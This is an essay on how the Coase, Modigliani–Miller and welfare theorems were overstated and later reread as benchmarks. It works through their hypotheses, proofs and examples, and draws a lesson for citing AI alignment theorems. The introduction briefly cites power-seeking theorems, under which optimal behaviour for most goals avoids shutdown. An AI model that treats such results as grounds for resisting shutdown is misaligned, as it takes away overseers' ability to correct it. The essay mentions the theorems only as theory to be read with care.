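# How the Coase, Modigliani–Miller and welfare theorems were overstated and later reread as benchmarks, and what this suggests for AI alignment theorems

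## What a theorem claims and how a summary can change it

The Coase theorem, the Modigliani–Miller theorem and the two welfare theorems are results about idealized economies. According to the Coase theorem, people who can bargain at no cost will reach an efficient arrangement, one that wastes no possible gain, whoever holds the legal rights at the start. According to the Modigliani–Miller theorem, in a world without taxes or bankruptcy costs, a company's value does not depend on how much of its money comes from lenders and how much from shareholders. The welfare theorems connect efficiency with complete competitive markets, in which everything people care about has a price and nobody is large enough to influence those prices.

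Economists, judges and regulators have at times read these results as descriptions of the real economy or as policy advice. Critics answered with counter-theorems and tests. Many economists now call the results benchmarks, meaning reference points for studying how real markets differ from ideal ones, though they disagree about what they accept by using the term.

People who cite theorems about AI have reason to study this history, because those theorems have the same form as the economic ones. Their conclusions hold under stated conditions, for instance that the best behaviour for most goals in a specified set keeps options open or avoids shutdown. Economists have had more than sixty years to see what happens when people repeat such results without their conditions, while the literature on power-seeking theorems in AI dates only from 2015.

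### Hypotheses and conclusions

A theorem has the form "if H, then C", where H stands for the hypotheses and C for the conclusion. A proof shows that C follows from H, but it does not show whether H is true of anything.

Bertrand Russell used geometry to explain this in *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903). Euclid's axioms imply that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, and other axioms imply other sums. As pure mathematics, these geometries are equally true, because each establishes only that a space with certain properties also has certain others. We need experiments to find out which one fits the space we live in. Russell wrote that applying a theorem to the world always requires "a new premiss", namely that "this particular entity satisfies the hypothesis in question". Two years earlier, in a magazine article for general readers, he had joked that in mathematics we never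 know "whether what we are saying is true". Molinsky, in *Quotations in Context*, judges the joke accurate because rules of inference work the same way on true and false hypotheses.

Russell's extra premise is easier to check when economists write down every hypothesis. Debreu, who helped give the welfare theorems their modern form, argued in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode* (1983), that explicit assumptions permit "a sounder judgment" of how far a theory applies to a particular situation.

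For example, by Newton's second law, a falling body's acceleration is the net force on it divided by its mass m. In air, its weight W pulls it down and air resistance, or drag, D pushes up. Its acceleration is therefore (W − D)/m, the formula in NASA's *Falling Object with Air Resistance*. Weight is mass times g, which is about 9.8 metres per second squared at the Earth's surface. In a vacuum, D is zero and the mass cancels, leaving an acceleration of g for every body, so a hammer and a feather fall together.

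That sentence leaves out part of H. The hammer and the feather must start at the same height and the same moment, and there must be no magnet under the hammer. The philosopher Uskali Mäki distinguishes idealizations that an author states, such as "transaction costs are zero", from factors that an author omits without saying so. Mäki notes in *The truth of false idealizations in modeling* that readers miss the unstated ones more easily.

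### Four uses of one result

The claim that a hammer and a feather fall at the same rate in a vacuum is conditional, so nothing that happens in an ordinary room counts against it. In 1971 the astronaut David Scott dropped both on the Moon. NASA's *The Apollo 15 Hammer-Feather Drop* (2018) quotes the mission report, which says that a 1.32-kilogram hammer and a 0.03-kilogram falcon feather, released from about 1.6 metres, struck the surface simultaneously, within the accuracy of the release. The algebra was valid without this experiment, which instead tested the premises that the lunar surface is close enough to a vacuum and that the physics behind the equations is right.

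Without three of its words, the sentence becomes "a hammer and a feather fall together", which is false because the hammer lands first on Earth, as NASA's *Hammer Versus Feather on the Moon* confirms. Someone who has seen the film from the Moon could easily remember the shorter version.

Somebody else might claim that air hardly matters for a falling hammer. This is a good-approximation assumption, the further empirical claim that the real world is close enough to a theorem's hypotheses for its conclusion to hold roughly. Measurement or a rough calculation can confirm it, but rechecking the proof cannot. Drag equals half the product of a drag coefficient, the air's density, the square of the speed and the area that the body presents to the air. The coefficient is 0.5 for a sphere and can reach 2 for irregular shapes, according to Nave, in *Terminal Velocity*. The value least favourable to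 the claim is 2. If the hammer has that coefficient and presents 100 square centimetres to air with a density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, then after a fall of 1.6 metres it moves at about 5.6 metres per second and the drag on it is about 0.38 newtons. Even then, the air cancels only 3 percent of the hammer's weight of about 13 newtons, and the hammer lands a little more than a thousandth of a second later than in a vacuum.

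If the feather has the same area and drag coefficient, the drag on it at 5.6 metres per second would also be 0.38 newtons. But the feather weighs only 0.29 newtons, so it never reaches that speed in this fall. When the hammer lands, the feather still has about 25 centimetres to go. An ordinary feather weighs much less than 30 grams and would lag much further. The assumption also fails for the hammer if it falls far enough. On the same figures, drag equals the hammer's weight at about 33 metres per second, so a hammer dropped from rest cannot fall faster than that. In a vacuum, a fall of 100 metres would bring it to 44 metres per second.

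Whether a departure is small enough to ignore also depends on how much accuracy someone needs. A physicist who wants to measure g to one part in a thousand can't ignore a delay of a thousandth of a second, though a television audience can. In Mäki's economic example, the claim that foreign trade has a negligible effect on inflation is more likely to be true of the United States than of Finland, and more likely to be true for a forecaster who can accept a larger error. Mäki's analysis builds on *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory* (Musgrave, 1981), which pointed out that economists use unrealistic assumptions for different purposes. "There is no foreign trade" can mean that trade has little effect on what is being studied, or that the theory covers only countries without trade. It can also mean merely that the author wants to begin with a simple case, which may be a good reason to make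 the assumption but isn't evidence that trade has little effect.

A proof for zero drag does not by itself show that a little drag makes only a little difference. For falling bodies it does, because the acceleration, (W − D)/m, changes smoothly with D. Galileo had evidence of this without a vacuum to experiment in. In his dialogue *Two New Sciences*, Salviati compares falls through different media and finds that bodies differ most in speed where the resistance is greatest. In mercury, gold sinks while most other heavy materials float. In air, a ball of gold would be less than four finger-breadths ahead of a ball of copper after falling 100 cubits. Salviati concludes that without any resistance all bodies would fall at the same speed. In other cases, a small departure from an assumption changes the result completely. For example, a pencil balanced exactly upright on its point stays up if nothing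 disturbs it, but falls over if it starts with even a slight tilt.

Finally, the vacuum case can serve as a benchmark, meaning an idealized result that we compare with the real case to see how the two differ and what effect each difference has. (This is unrelated to the benchmarks that developers use to score AI models.) Suppose that at some moment a falling feather accelerates at 4.9 metres per second squared. In a vacuum it would accelerate at 9.8, so the drag at that moment must equal half the feather's weight. The benchmark is useful here even though the good-approximation assumption fails for the feather. Using it this way does require some knowledge of what could cause the difference. An observer who had never heard of drag could not explain the missing 4.9, but the theorem would still help somewhat. If H guarantees C, and C fails, then some part of H must be false, so the observer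 could look for the cause by checking each hypothesis.

### How a restatement changes the meaning

People rarely quote a theorem in full. They restate it for a textbook, a legal brief or a speech, and its meaning can shift as they do, usually because a hypothesis goes missing or the conclusion grows. Verbal drift is a convenient name for this. It can go a long way. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, counts "literally dozens" of different statements of that one theorem, many of them inconsistent with others. The commonest changes, and one related mistake in reasoning, look like this when applied to the hammer and the feather:

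- A hypothesis drops out: "in a vacuum they fall together" becomes "they fall together".
- A possibility becomes the usual case: "there are conditions under which they fall together" becomes "normally they fall together".
- The conclusion grows: "they land at the same time" becomes "they land equally hard".
- A term in H stretches: "without air resistance" becomes "without interference", and anything that separates the two then counts as interference.
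- A policy follows from a fact: "air slows the feather" becomes "we should pump the air out of the room".
- The failure of H passes for the failure of C: "this room has air in it, so no two objects here can land together", although two identical hammers do.

Anyone who has the original sentence will notice a missing hypothesis. A stretched term is harder to spot, because the words can stay the same while their meaning widens. The step to a policy often looks like common sense, but it assumes that the goal is worth having and that the remedy does less harm than the problem it removes, and the theorem supplies neither premise. For example, pumping the air out of a room would make the feather fall as fast as the hammer, but it would also kill everyone inside. Medema likewise describes the Coase theorem as a statement about what happens, "without direct normative implications".

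Critics of a theorem are more prone to the last mistake on the list. The hypotheses are sufficient for the conclusion but may not be necessary, so C can hold for some other reason when H is false. In *An Anti-Hayekian Manifesto*, Roemer separates the relevant objections in discussing a book by the economist Joseph Stiglitz. On Roemer's reading, Stiglitz argues only that the hypotheses of the welfare theorems fail to describe real capitalist economies, not that the theorems are false. If the hypotheses do fail, the theorems give no assurance about those economies. Stiglitz also makes the stronger claim that the markets in them are actually inefficient, which needs a separate argument.

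### The economic terms

Leverage is how much a firm relies on debt rather than equity, its shareholders' money. If the owner of a $100,000 bakery borrowed $60,000 to buy it, the owner's stake is $40,000, and a $10,000 rise in the bakery's value increases that stake by 25 percent. If the owner had borrowed only $10,000, the stake would be $90,000, and the same rise would increase it by about 11 percent. Leverage magnifies percentage losses in the same way.

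Arbitrage is buying and selling equivalent assets at different prices for a riskless profit. If a share trades at $50 on one exchange and $51 on another at the same moment, a trader can buy on the first, sell on the second and keep the dollar, less any fees. As traders do this, the two prices move closer together.

An externality is a cost or benefit that one party's activity creates for another and that market prices don't reflect. For example, soot from a factory dirties the washing at the laundry next door, and the factory pays nothing for the damage. An example of a benefit is a beekeeper's bees pollinating a neighbour's orchard for free.

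The laundry could offer the factory money to fit a filter. Somebody would then have to negotiate the price, write the contract and check that the filter was running. The costs of doing this, and of finding someone to bargain with in the first place, are called transaction costs. They may be modest with one laundry, but if the soot falls on ten thousand households, the households must first find one another and agree on who pays. Economists dispute how much else the term covers. If it covers whatever stops people from reaching an efficient bargain, then "without transaction costs, people reach an efficient bargain" is true by definition and no observation could count against it. Medema lists "tautology" among the charges critics have brought against the Coase theorem.

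A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices and quantities at which all markets clear and everyone takes prices as given, with each producer earning the largest profit available and each consumer choosing the best bundle they can afford. Suppose that at $5 a bushel farmers want to sell 1,000 bushels of wheat and millers want to buy 1,000, so the wheat market clears. At $6, farmers would offer more than millers would buy. In equilibrium, supply must match demand for every good at once.

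An allocation is Pareto efficient when no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. If Ann has all the tea and prefers coffee, while Ben has all the coffee and prefers tea, their allocation is not Pareto efficient, because a swap would make both better off. If Ann has all the tea and all the coffee, and wants every bit of it, the allocation is Pareto efficient, even though Ben has nothing. According to the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, subject to some exceptions. Blaug, in *The Fundamental Theorems of Modern Welfare Economics, Historically Contemplated*, names externalities, economies of scale and imperfect information among the exceptions.

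## The welfare theorems: what was proved between 1906 and 1954

In 1906 the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto published an observation about competitive markets that economists took almost half a century to turn into theorems with explicit hypotheses. Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu filled the last large gap in 1954, when they proved that a competitive equilibrium exists under stated conditions. The labels "first" and "second" theorem came later. Blaug finds them in a 1963 article by Arrow and says they had become standard by about 1970.

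### Pareto and Barone

Many nineteenth-century economists judged an economy by the total happiness of its members, which meant comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. Pareto rejected such comparisons because he thought a utility number only records how one person ranks different bundles of goods, so adding Ann's number to Ben's is meaningless. He claimed only that free competition leads to an allocation that economists now call Pareto efficient, which can be judged without such comparisons. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell objected that Pareto had confused this property with the best outcome for society. As HET Website's *The Paretian System* recounts, Wicksell pointed out that an economy has infinitely many efficient allocations, and that competition need not produce the socially best one.

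The Italian economist Enrico Barone came close to the modern proof in *The Ministry of Production in the Collectivist State* (1908). He added up everything that people consume and save, counting leisure as a good, and valued it all at competitive prices. Under competition, the price of each product equals its cost and producers use the cheapest methods. Barone showed that any departure from these two conditions lowers the total, valued at the original prices. If some people gain from the departure, others therefore lose more, so the winners could not fully compensate the losers.

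He also warned that competition does not maximize the output of goods, since output would be larger if everyone gave up some leisure, and that not every individual does better under competition than under any other system. People often said that competition maximized output, so they were evidently overstating the result before anyone had a general proof.

### The first theorem and its proof

In modern notation, a bundle x lists how much of each good someone consumes, and p·x is its cost at prices p, the sum of each good's quantity times its price. Person i starts with a bundle wᵢ and owns a share of each firm's profits, and each firm's shares add up to one. Firm j chooses a production plan yⱼ, with outputs positive and inputs negative, so p·yⱼ is its profit.

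The first welfare theorem, that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, holds under these hypotheses:

- Price-taking: people and firms treat prices as beyond their influence.
- Complete markets: everything that anyone cares about has a price, and everyone faces the same prices.
- No externalities: people's satisfaction depends only on their own bundles, and a firm's production possibilities do not depend on what anyone else does.
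- Non-satiation: whatever bundle a person has, some slightly different bundle would be better.

To prove the theorem by contradiction, take an equilibrium with prices p and suppose that another feasible set of bundles x′ᵢ and production plans y′ⱼ would make Ann better off and nobody worse off.

1. At prices p, Ann's new bundle costs more than her income. Otherwise she could have bought it, and she would have done so because she prefers it.
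2. Everyone else's new bundle costs at least as much as their income. Ben likes his new bundle at least as much as his old one. If it cost less than his income, he could also have afforded some slightly different bundle that was better still, and he would have bought that.
3. Together, the new bundles therefore cost more than everyone's income combined. That income is the value of all the initial goods plus all the profits, so Σ p·x′ᵢ > Σ p·wᵢ + Σ p·yⱼ.
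4. Each firm already chose its most profitable plan at these prices, so its new plan earns no more than its old one. It follows that Σ p·x′ᵢ > Σ p·wᵢ + Σ p·y′ⱼ.
5. But people cannot consume more of any good than the initial stock plus what firms produce. Since no price is negative, the new bundles cannot cost more than those goods are worth. This contradicts step 4, so the alternative is impossible.

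Steps 1 and 4 rely on price-taking. A monopolist might choose not to produce a larger output that would be more profitable at today's prices, because the extra sales would push the price down. Its plan is then not the most profitable one at prices p, so step 4 fails.

Steps 1 and 2 also need complete markets. If Ann's new situation is better because of something that nobody sells, such as a quieter street, it need not cost more than her income. Externalities cause similar problems and can also make step 4 fail. If the factory next door stopped emitting soot, the laundry could wash more sheets with the same soap and labour. It had not already done so because the soot prevented it, not because the plan was unprofitable.

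Step 2 requires non-satiation. Suppose Ann owns nearly all the food and doesn't care what she has. Whatever she keeps is then a best choice for her at any prices, so the market can clear while she holds food that Ben would enjoy. Giving it to him would help him without hurting her, so the equilibrium is inefficient.

The proof assumes an equilibrium, so it cannot show that one exists. It also does not show how buyers and sellers would find the right prices, or whether prices would return to equilibrium after a disturbance. It does not address fairness either, and an equilibrium can leave a very unequal starting distribution almost unchanged.

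### An efficient and very unequal outcome

Ann has 10 kilos of rice and 9 kilos of beans, and Ben has 1 kilo of beans and no rice. Each has utility xy, where x is kilos of rice and y is kilos of beans. (With only two people, price-taking is hard to believe, since Ann could hold out for better terms. It becomes more plausible with ten thousand people like Ann and ten thousand like Ben.)

Anyone with utility xy does best by spending half their income on each food. Let a kilo of rice cost 1 and a kilo of beans cost q. Ann's income is then 10 + 9q and Ben's is q, so together they want to buy (10 + 10q)/2 kilos of rice. There are 10 kilos, so the rice market clears only if q = 1. Ann's income is then 19 and she buys 9.5 kilos of each food. Ben's income is 1 and he buys half a kilo of each. Ann therefore gives Ben just half a kilo of rice in exchange for half a kilo of beans, which raises her utility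 from 90 to 90.25 and his from 0 to 0.25.

The result is efficient. Ben would need more than 1 kilo of food to have more than 0.25, because two numbers that add up to 1 have a product of at most 0.25. Ann needs at least 19 kilos to keep her 90.25. Together they would need more than 20 kilos, but there are only 20. The same argument shows that Ann cannot gain without Ben losing.

Giving each person five kilos of each food is also efficient, with a utility of 25 apiece. Adding up the utilities can't settle which outcome is better, because the totals depend on the scale used. When utility is xy, the unequal outcome has the higher total, 90.5 to 50. The square root of xy ranks every bundle in the same order, so it describes the same tastes, but on that scale both outcomes total 10. With the fourth root, the equal outcome has the higher total, 4.47 to 3.79. This is why Pareto refused to add utilities.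 Choosing between the two outcomes requires a judgment about distribution that can't be derived from tastes alone.

### Hotelling, transfers and the second theorem

The second welfare theorem concerns a society that has made such a judgment. Barone had already advised anyone who wanted to benefit some people at others' expense to use direct transfers rather than interfere with prices and costs, because direct transfers do less harm to the losers for the same benefit to the winners. He added the condition that the transfers must not noticeably alter production.

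Ann and Ben's economy shows what he had in mind. Suppose a government tries to help Ben by fixing the price of a kilo of beans at 2 kilos of rice. Ben would like to sell half a kilo of beans at this price. But Ann now wants to sell beans too, since her best bundle would be 14 kilos of rice and 7 of beans. Nobody wants to buy beans, so they don't trade and Ben's utility stays at zero. If the government instead moves 9 kilos of beans from Ann to Ben before they trade, Ann starts with 10 kilos of rice and Ben with 10 kilos of beans. At a price of 1 kilo of rice per kilo of beans, each swaps half of what they have and ends up with 5 kilos of each food.

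The transfer works because it is a lump-sum transfer, meaning that nothing Ann or Ben does can change its size. The American economist Harold Hotelling brought such payments into debates on public policy with *The General Welfare in Relation to Problems of Taxation* (1938), which revived the French engineer Jules Dupuit's argument that welfare is greatest when everything sells at marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. Hotelling concluded that the toll bridges around New York were inefficient. Suppose a bridge costs $1 million a year to maintain however many people use it. A toll turns away some drivers who would have benefited from crossing and saves almost nothing. But without a toll the bridge earns nothing, so the $1 million has to come from somewhere else.

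Hotelling wanted taxes to cover the losses from marginal-cost pricing. Blaug reports that Hotelling counted taxes on land rent, inheritances and even annual income as lump-sum taxes, and that critics immediately rebuked him for this. *The Relation of Prices to Marginal Costs in an Optimum System* (1939) says the result had "revolutionary implications" for electric power and railways. In *A Final Note* (1939), Hotelling referred to his paper's "fundamental theorems" and listed among their assumptions that prices would equal marginal costs if there were no excise taxes.

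Historians differ over who deserves credit for the second theorem. Blaug dates it to the debate that followed Hotelling's article, while the HET Website treats it as central to what Pareto and Barone wrote on socialist planning. Barone clearly gave the advice about transfers thirty years before Hotelling, but advice to prefer one kind of transfer is weaker than the theorem, which covers every efficient allocation. Arrow and Debreu each published a general treatment in 1951. Earlier economists had mostly used calculus to study small changes, which works badly when people consume none of some goods, as nearly everyone does. Arrow and Debreu used the geometry of convex sets instead.

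A set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members. If production is convex, a firm that can carry out two plans can also carry out any blend of them, which rules out economies of scale. If preferences are convex, a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either. According to the second welfare theorem, if production and preferences are convex and people are price-takers in complete markets without externalities, then any Pareto efficient allocation can be a competitive equilibrium after suitable lump-sum transfers. The entry *Welfare Economics* in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* (1987) states this for "almost any" such allocation, because there are borderline exceptions, such as when someone has no income.

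The proof of the second theorem has to find the prices, which the proof of the first takes as given. It starts with an efficient allocation and compares two sets. One contains every combination of total quantities of goods that would be enough to make everyone better off, and the other contains every combination the economy can supply. Because the allocation is efficient, the sets cannot overlap. If both are convex, a flat surface fits between them, and its slope gives the relative prices of the goods. At those prices, any bundle that a person prefers to their assigned one costs more, and no firm can earn more by changing its plan. Transfers then give each person exactly enough income to buy their assigned bundle.

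Without convexity, there may be no such surface. Suppose Ann and Ben each have 5 kilos of rice and 5 of beans, but Ann now dislikes mixing them. Her utility is x² + y², so she would rather have 10 kilos of either food than 5 of both. Ben wants rice and beans in equal amounts and has no use for a surplus of either. The allocation is efficient, because Ben loses if he gives up any of either food and gains only if Ann gives up some of both. Yet Ann would not keep what she has at any prices. If the prices are equal, she can end up with 10 kilos of one food by trading, and if they differ, she can get more than 10 kilos of the cheaper one.

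Hotelling's bridge is an example from production, since half the maintenance budget does not maintain half a usable bridge. If crossings are worth more than $1 million a year in total, it is efficient to keep the bridge open to everyone. But a company that takes prices as given would never run it without a toll and lose $1 million a year. Hotelling's policy therefore needs an authority to cover the loss, because prices and transfers between consumers are not enough.

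### Does an equilibrium exist?

If no competitive equilibrium existed, the first theorem would still be true, but only vacuously, because there would be no equilibrium for it to describe. Barone believed he had dealt with this problem by counting. He found as many independent equations as unknown prices and quantities, and concluded that the system was determinate. But having as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee a solution. For example, no values of x and y satisfy both x + y = 1 and x + y = 2. Even when a system has a solution, some of the prices in it may be negative.

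Ann's dislike of mixing can leave the market without an equilibrium. If both people start with 5 kilos of each food, then at any prices Ann wants at least 10 kilos of one food, and Ben wants 5 kilos of it. Together they want at least 15 kilos, but there are only 10, so no prices clear the market. In the 1930s, the mathematician Abraham Wald had found another exchange economy without an equilibrium, and had also proved that equilibria exist in two more specialized models.

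Arrow and Debreu (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, combined production, exchange and consumption in a single model with a finite number of goods. The same good at two places or dates counts as two goods, so wheat in Chicago next May has its own price today. They assumed convexity and ruled out satiation. They then treated the economy as a kind of game and added an imaginary player who sets prices to maximize the value of excess demand. Because people cannot spend more than their incomes, that value cannot be above zero in a solution of the game. If some good were in short supply, the player could put all the weight on its price and reach a value above zero. So in a solution no good is in short supply. They also had to prove that the game has a solution.

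Arrow and Debreu's simplest version also assumes that everyone starts with some of every good to sell, an assumption they called "clearly unrealistic". It guarantees that everyone has an income. In a second version, each person need only be able to supply some kind of labour that is useful in making things people want, which they expected to hold in many actual situations. An equilibrium can exist without either condition, as in the first rice and beans example, where Ben has no rice and cannot work.

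Arrow and Debreu called the existence of an equilibrium one check on whether the competitive model is useful as a description. They left two questions open: whether there is only one equilibrium, and whether a market out of equilibrium would move towards it. They wrote that answering the second would require specifying how a competitive market behaves over time.

### The same equations for a planner

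In his article on socialism, Barone imagined a state that owns the land and the factories, where a Ministry of Production decides what they make. There is no money, but the ministry fixes the ratios at which goods and work exchange. People spend their earnings as they please, and each also receives a share of the income from state property. The ministry keeps adjusting production and the ratios as long as the gains from a change exceed the losses. It stops when the ratio for each product matches its cost and the cost is as low as possible. These are also the conditions for competition, so Barone concluded that the same equations describe both systems. The ministry would even have to charge for the use of land and machines that belong to everybody, because people would otherwise waste them.

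The proof of the first theorem shows why this is possible. Ownership matters only in step 3, which requires that all the initial goods and all the profits belong to someone. Whether they belong to shareholders or, in equal parts, to every citizen doesn't change the other steps.

Bradley and Mosca (2014), in *Enrico Barone's 'Ministry of Production'*, credit Barone with showing that an efficient planned economy is theoretically possible, and note that in recent years his article has been widely cited but not very widely read. The article offers socialists little encouragement. Barone ridiculed the idea that planned production would run on different principles from competitive production, since prices, wages, interest, rent and profit would all have to return under other names. He also denied that the ministry could solve its equations on paper. Collecting everyone's demands at every set of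 prices would be a huge job, though a conceivable one. But to find the cheapest methods of production, the ministry would have to try them out on a large scale and abandon the failures, much as competing firms do.

In the 1930s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner took up the argument on the socialist side. Ludwig von Mises and other critics had argued that a socialist economy could not gather the information needed to coordinate production. Lange replied, according to *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, that a Central Planning Board would only have to announce prices. The managers of state factories would respond much as capitalist managers do, in effect by maximizing profits. With the right prices, the board could bring about any efficient production plan, which is the second theorem applied to production.

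The theorem supports Lange only in showing that suitable prices exist if production is convex. It does not show that a board could discover them, which is what Mises doubted. Arrow and Debreu had not shown that a market would discover them either, so defenders of the market could not base that claim on the theorems.

Arrow and Debreu published their general versions of the theorems in 1951. That same year, Koopmans's *Efficient Allocation of Resources* described much of the literature on efficient production as part of a "grand debate" between private enterprise and central direction. Both sides relied on the same mathematics, which socialists helped to create. *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* credits Lerner (1934), Lange (1942) and Arrow (1951) as the first to state and prove the first theorem rigorously.

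## Modigliani and Miller on debt and the value of a firm, 1958 to 1963

As with the welfare theorems, economists had the idea behind the Modigliani–Miller theorem well before they had a proof. The investment theorist John Burr Williams published the idea in 1938, and Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller published a proof in 1958. In the same article, they used data on electric utilities and oil companies to argue that real markets behave roughly as the theorem predicts.

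### Why debt looked cheap

Lenders usually accept a lower return than shareholders, because a company must pay its lenders first. Many finance specialists concluded from this that a moderate amount of debt makes a company worth more. Durand (1952), in *Costs of Debt and Equity Funds for Business*, compared two methods that analysts then used to value companies by applying both to an imaginary manufacturer that earns $2 million a year before interest.

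Under the net-income method, the shares are worth ten times whatever remains after interest. Without debt, the manufacturer's shares are worth $20 million. If it has $5 million of bonds at 4 percent, interest takes $200,000 a year, so the shares are worth $18 million, and shares and bonds together are worth $23 million. The company has apparently become $3 million more valuable without earning any more. Supporters of this method admitted that the gains had a limit, because heavy debt makes both bonds and shares risky. They therefore believed that there was a best mix of debt and equity and that managers should try to find it.

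Under the operating-income method, the whole company is worth ten times its earnings before interest, or $20 million, however much it borrows. The shares are worth whatever remains after subtracting the bonds. Durand thought this method was more logical, because borrowing only divides a company's risk among different people, and the other method seemed to let investors "raise themselves by their own bootstraps".

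Even so, he thought that a company could gain by borrowing, for a different reason. Law, taxes and prejudice kept many investors, including banks and insurance companies, out of shares. They competed for safe bonds and paid what Durand called a "super premium" for safety. Suppose the manufacturer's bonds would have to yield 5 percent in an unrestricted market, but these investors accept 4. The manufacturer can then borrow $5 million by promising $200,000 a year in interest. At 5 percent, the same promise would raise only $4 million. The shareholders gain the $1 million difference, and the company's total value rises to $21 million.

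Williams had defended the view behind the operating-income method. Rubinstein (2003) quotes his argument in *Great Moments in Financial Economics*. Williams imagined one investor who owns all of a company's bonds and shares. Apart from income tax, this investor doesn't care how the company's earnings are split between interest and dividends, since the total is the same. Williams called this the "Law of the Conservation of Investment Value", by analogy with the conservation of matter and energy.

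Most companies have many owners, however, and Williams did not explain why their separate valuations should add up to the same total. The economist Walter Morton agreed in 1954 about the single owner, but argued that the total can be higher when cautious people can buy just the bonds and bolder people just the shares. Williams expected exceptions in practice and thought promoters and investment bankers would profit from them. Rubinstein still credits Williams with the theorem, and Modigliani and Miller with setting out the arbitrage clearly.

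### Proposition I and its proof

According to Proposition I of Modigliani and Miller (1958), in *The Cost of Capital, Corporation Finance and the Theory of Investment*, the market value V of a firm, meaning its debt D plus its equity E, does not depend on how much of it is debt. In symbols, V = D + E = X/r_0. Here X is the firm's expected yearly profit before interest, and r_0 is the expected return on the shares of a debt-free firm with the same kind of risk. The proposition holds under these hypotheses:

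- Risk classes: every firm belongs to a class in which all firms' profits rise and fall in exact proportion.
- Perfect markets: trading costs nothing, nobody is large enough to influence prices, and equivalent assets sell at the same price.
- Safe debt at one interest rate: everyone regards all debts as certain to pay, and individuals can borrow on the same terms as firms.
- No taxes.
- Fixed profits: a firm's choice between debt and equity does not change what it earns.

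The last hypothesis is easy to miss, because it enters the proof only through the use of the same symbol, X, for the profits of two firms with different debts. Rubinstein gives a long list of what it rules out, including bankruptcy costs, managers who run a firm differently when it is in debt, and investors who learn something about a firm's prospects from its decision to borrow.

For the proof, take two firms in the same class that each expect to earn 1,000 a year. U has no debt and is worth 10,000. L has 5,000 of debt at 5 percent, and its equity is priced at 5,500, so L as a whole is worth 10,500. An investor who owns 10 percent of L's equity receives a tenth of the 750 that remains after interest, or 75 a year. This investor can do better:

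1. Sell the shares in L for 550. This step needs perfect markets, since a broker's fee or a fall in the price would reduce the proceeds.
2. Borrow 500 at 5 percent. This step needs individuals to be able to borrow on the firm's terms.
3. Buy 10 percent of U for 1,000, and keep the 50 left over. This step needs a debt-free firm in L's risk class.
4. Collect 100 a year from U and pay 25 in interest, which leaves 75. This step needs the absence of taxes, and profits that do not depend on financing.

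The investor has the same income as before and an extra 50, so L was overpriced. Other investors who notice this sell L's shares and buy U's until the two firms are worth the same.

The two incomes have to match in bad years as well as on average. If both firms earn only 600, the shares in L pay 35, and the shares in U pay 60, which leaves 35 after the investor pays 25 in interest. But if both firms earn 200, L can't pay its 250 of interest. Its shareholders receive nothing and owe nothing, while the investor who switched to U receives 20 and owes 25. The incomes therefore match in every year only if L's profits always cover its interest, which is why the proof assumes safe debt.

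Personal borrowing is the most doubtful of the steps. If individuals had to pay 6 percent, interest of 25 a year would support a loan of only 417. The investor would then need 583 in cash to buy a tenth of U, more than the 550 from selling the shares in L. L's equity could rise to about 5,830 before the switch became profitable. An interest rate one percentage point higher for individuals would thus allow L to be worth 8 percent more than U.

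The proof that L can't be worth less than U doesn't require investors to borrow. Suppose L's equity is priced at 4,500, so that L is worth 9,500 in total. Someone who owns 10 percent of U can sell that stake for 1,000 and buy 10 percent of L's equity for 450 and 10 percent of its debt for 500. The new holdings pay 75 in dividends and 25 in interest, the same 100 as before, and the investor again has 50 left over. Buying a company's bonds along with its shares undoes the effect of its borrowing, and most investors can buy bonds.

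Neither trade depends on how much the investor dislikes risk, because the income is the same before and after. Modigliani and Miller regarded this as the crucial difference from earlier arguments, which relied on investors moving between shares and bonds when the returns no longer matched their risks. Miller gave a shorter explanation as a witness in a 1997 lawsuit, quoted in Gifford's *How does M&M hold up today?* (1998). He told a joke in which a pizza man asks the baseball player Yogi Berra whether to cut his pizza into quarters, and Berra asks for eight pieces because he is hungry. Miller's point was that dividing a firm's income differently between shareholders and lenders doesn't change the firm's value, just as cutting a pizza into more pieces doesn't change the amount of pizza.

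### What shareholders demand from a firm in debt

If debt is cheaper than equity and yet borrowing does not make a firm more valuable, something must offset the saving. According to Proposition II, the offset is a higher return on the firm's shares. The expected return on equity, r_E, is the profit left after interest divided by the value of the equity, or (X − r_D × D)/E, where r_D is the interest rate. By Proposition I, X equals r_0(D + E). Substituting this for X gives

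r_E = r_0 + (D/E)(r_0 − r_D).

If r_0 is 10 percent, r_D is 5 percent and the firm has equal amounts of debt and equity, the shares return 15 percent. Half the firm's capital then costs 5 percent and half costs 15 percent, so the average is 10 percent, the same as with no debt. Shareholders require the extra return because leverage magnifies their losses. The net-income method did not account for this because it valued shares at ten times earnings whether the firm had no debt or a moderate amount.

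It follows that a firm should invest only if it expects to earn at least r_0, however it raises the money. Modigliani and Miller called this rule Proposition III. In their example, r_0 is 10 percent, the interest rate is 4 percent, and a debt-free firm worth 10,000 can spend 100 on a project that yields 8 percent. If the firm borrows the 100, its shareholders lose money even though the project earns more than the interest. The extra 8 a year, discounted at 10 percent, is worth only 80, so the firm's value rises to 10,080. The lenders are owed 100 of that, which leaves the shareholders with 9,980.

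Modigliani and Miller expected hasty readers to conclude that the choice between debt and equity is "a matter of indifference". They warned against this in the same article that stated the theorem, and gave some reasons why financing matters. Owners who know of a project that the market has not yet noticed might borrow now and sell shares later at a better price. Managers might avoid loans that give lenders a say in running the firm. These reasons come from outside the proof, which assumes that investors agree about each firm's expected earnings and that managers serve the shareholders.

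### Utilities and oil companies

Modigliani and Miller assumed that their theorem was a good approximation for real markets. They said that their propositions describe "the central tendency around which observations will scatter", and that anyone who disagreed must believe in large, systematic and permanent market imperfections. They saw that only evidence could settle the question, but they called the existing evidence "amazingly skimpy". They reanalysed the data from two studies, F. B. Allen's of 43 large electric utilities, using averages for 1947 and 1948, and Robert Smith's of 42 oil companies in 1953.

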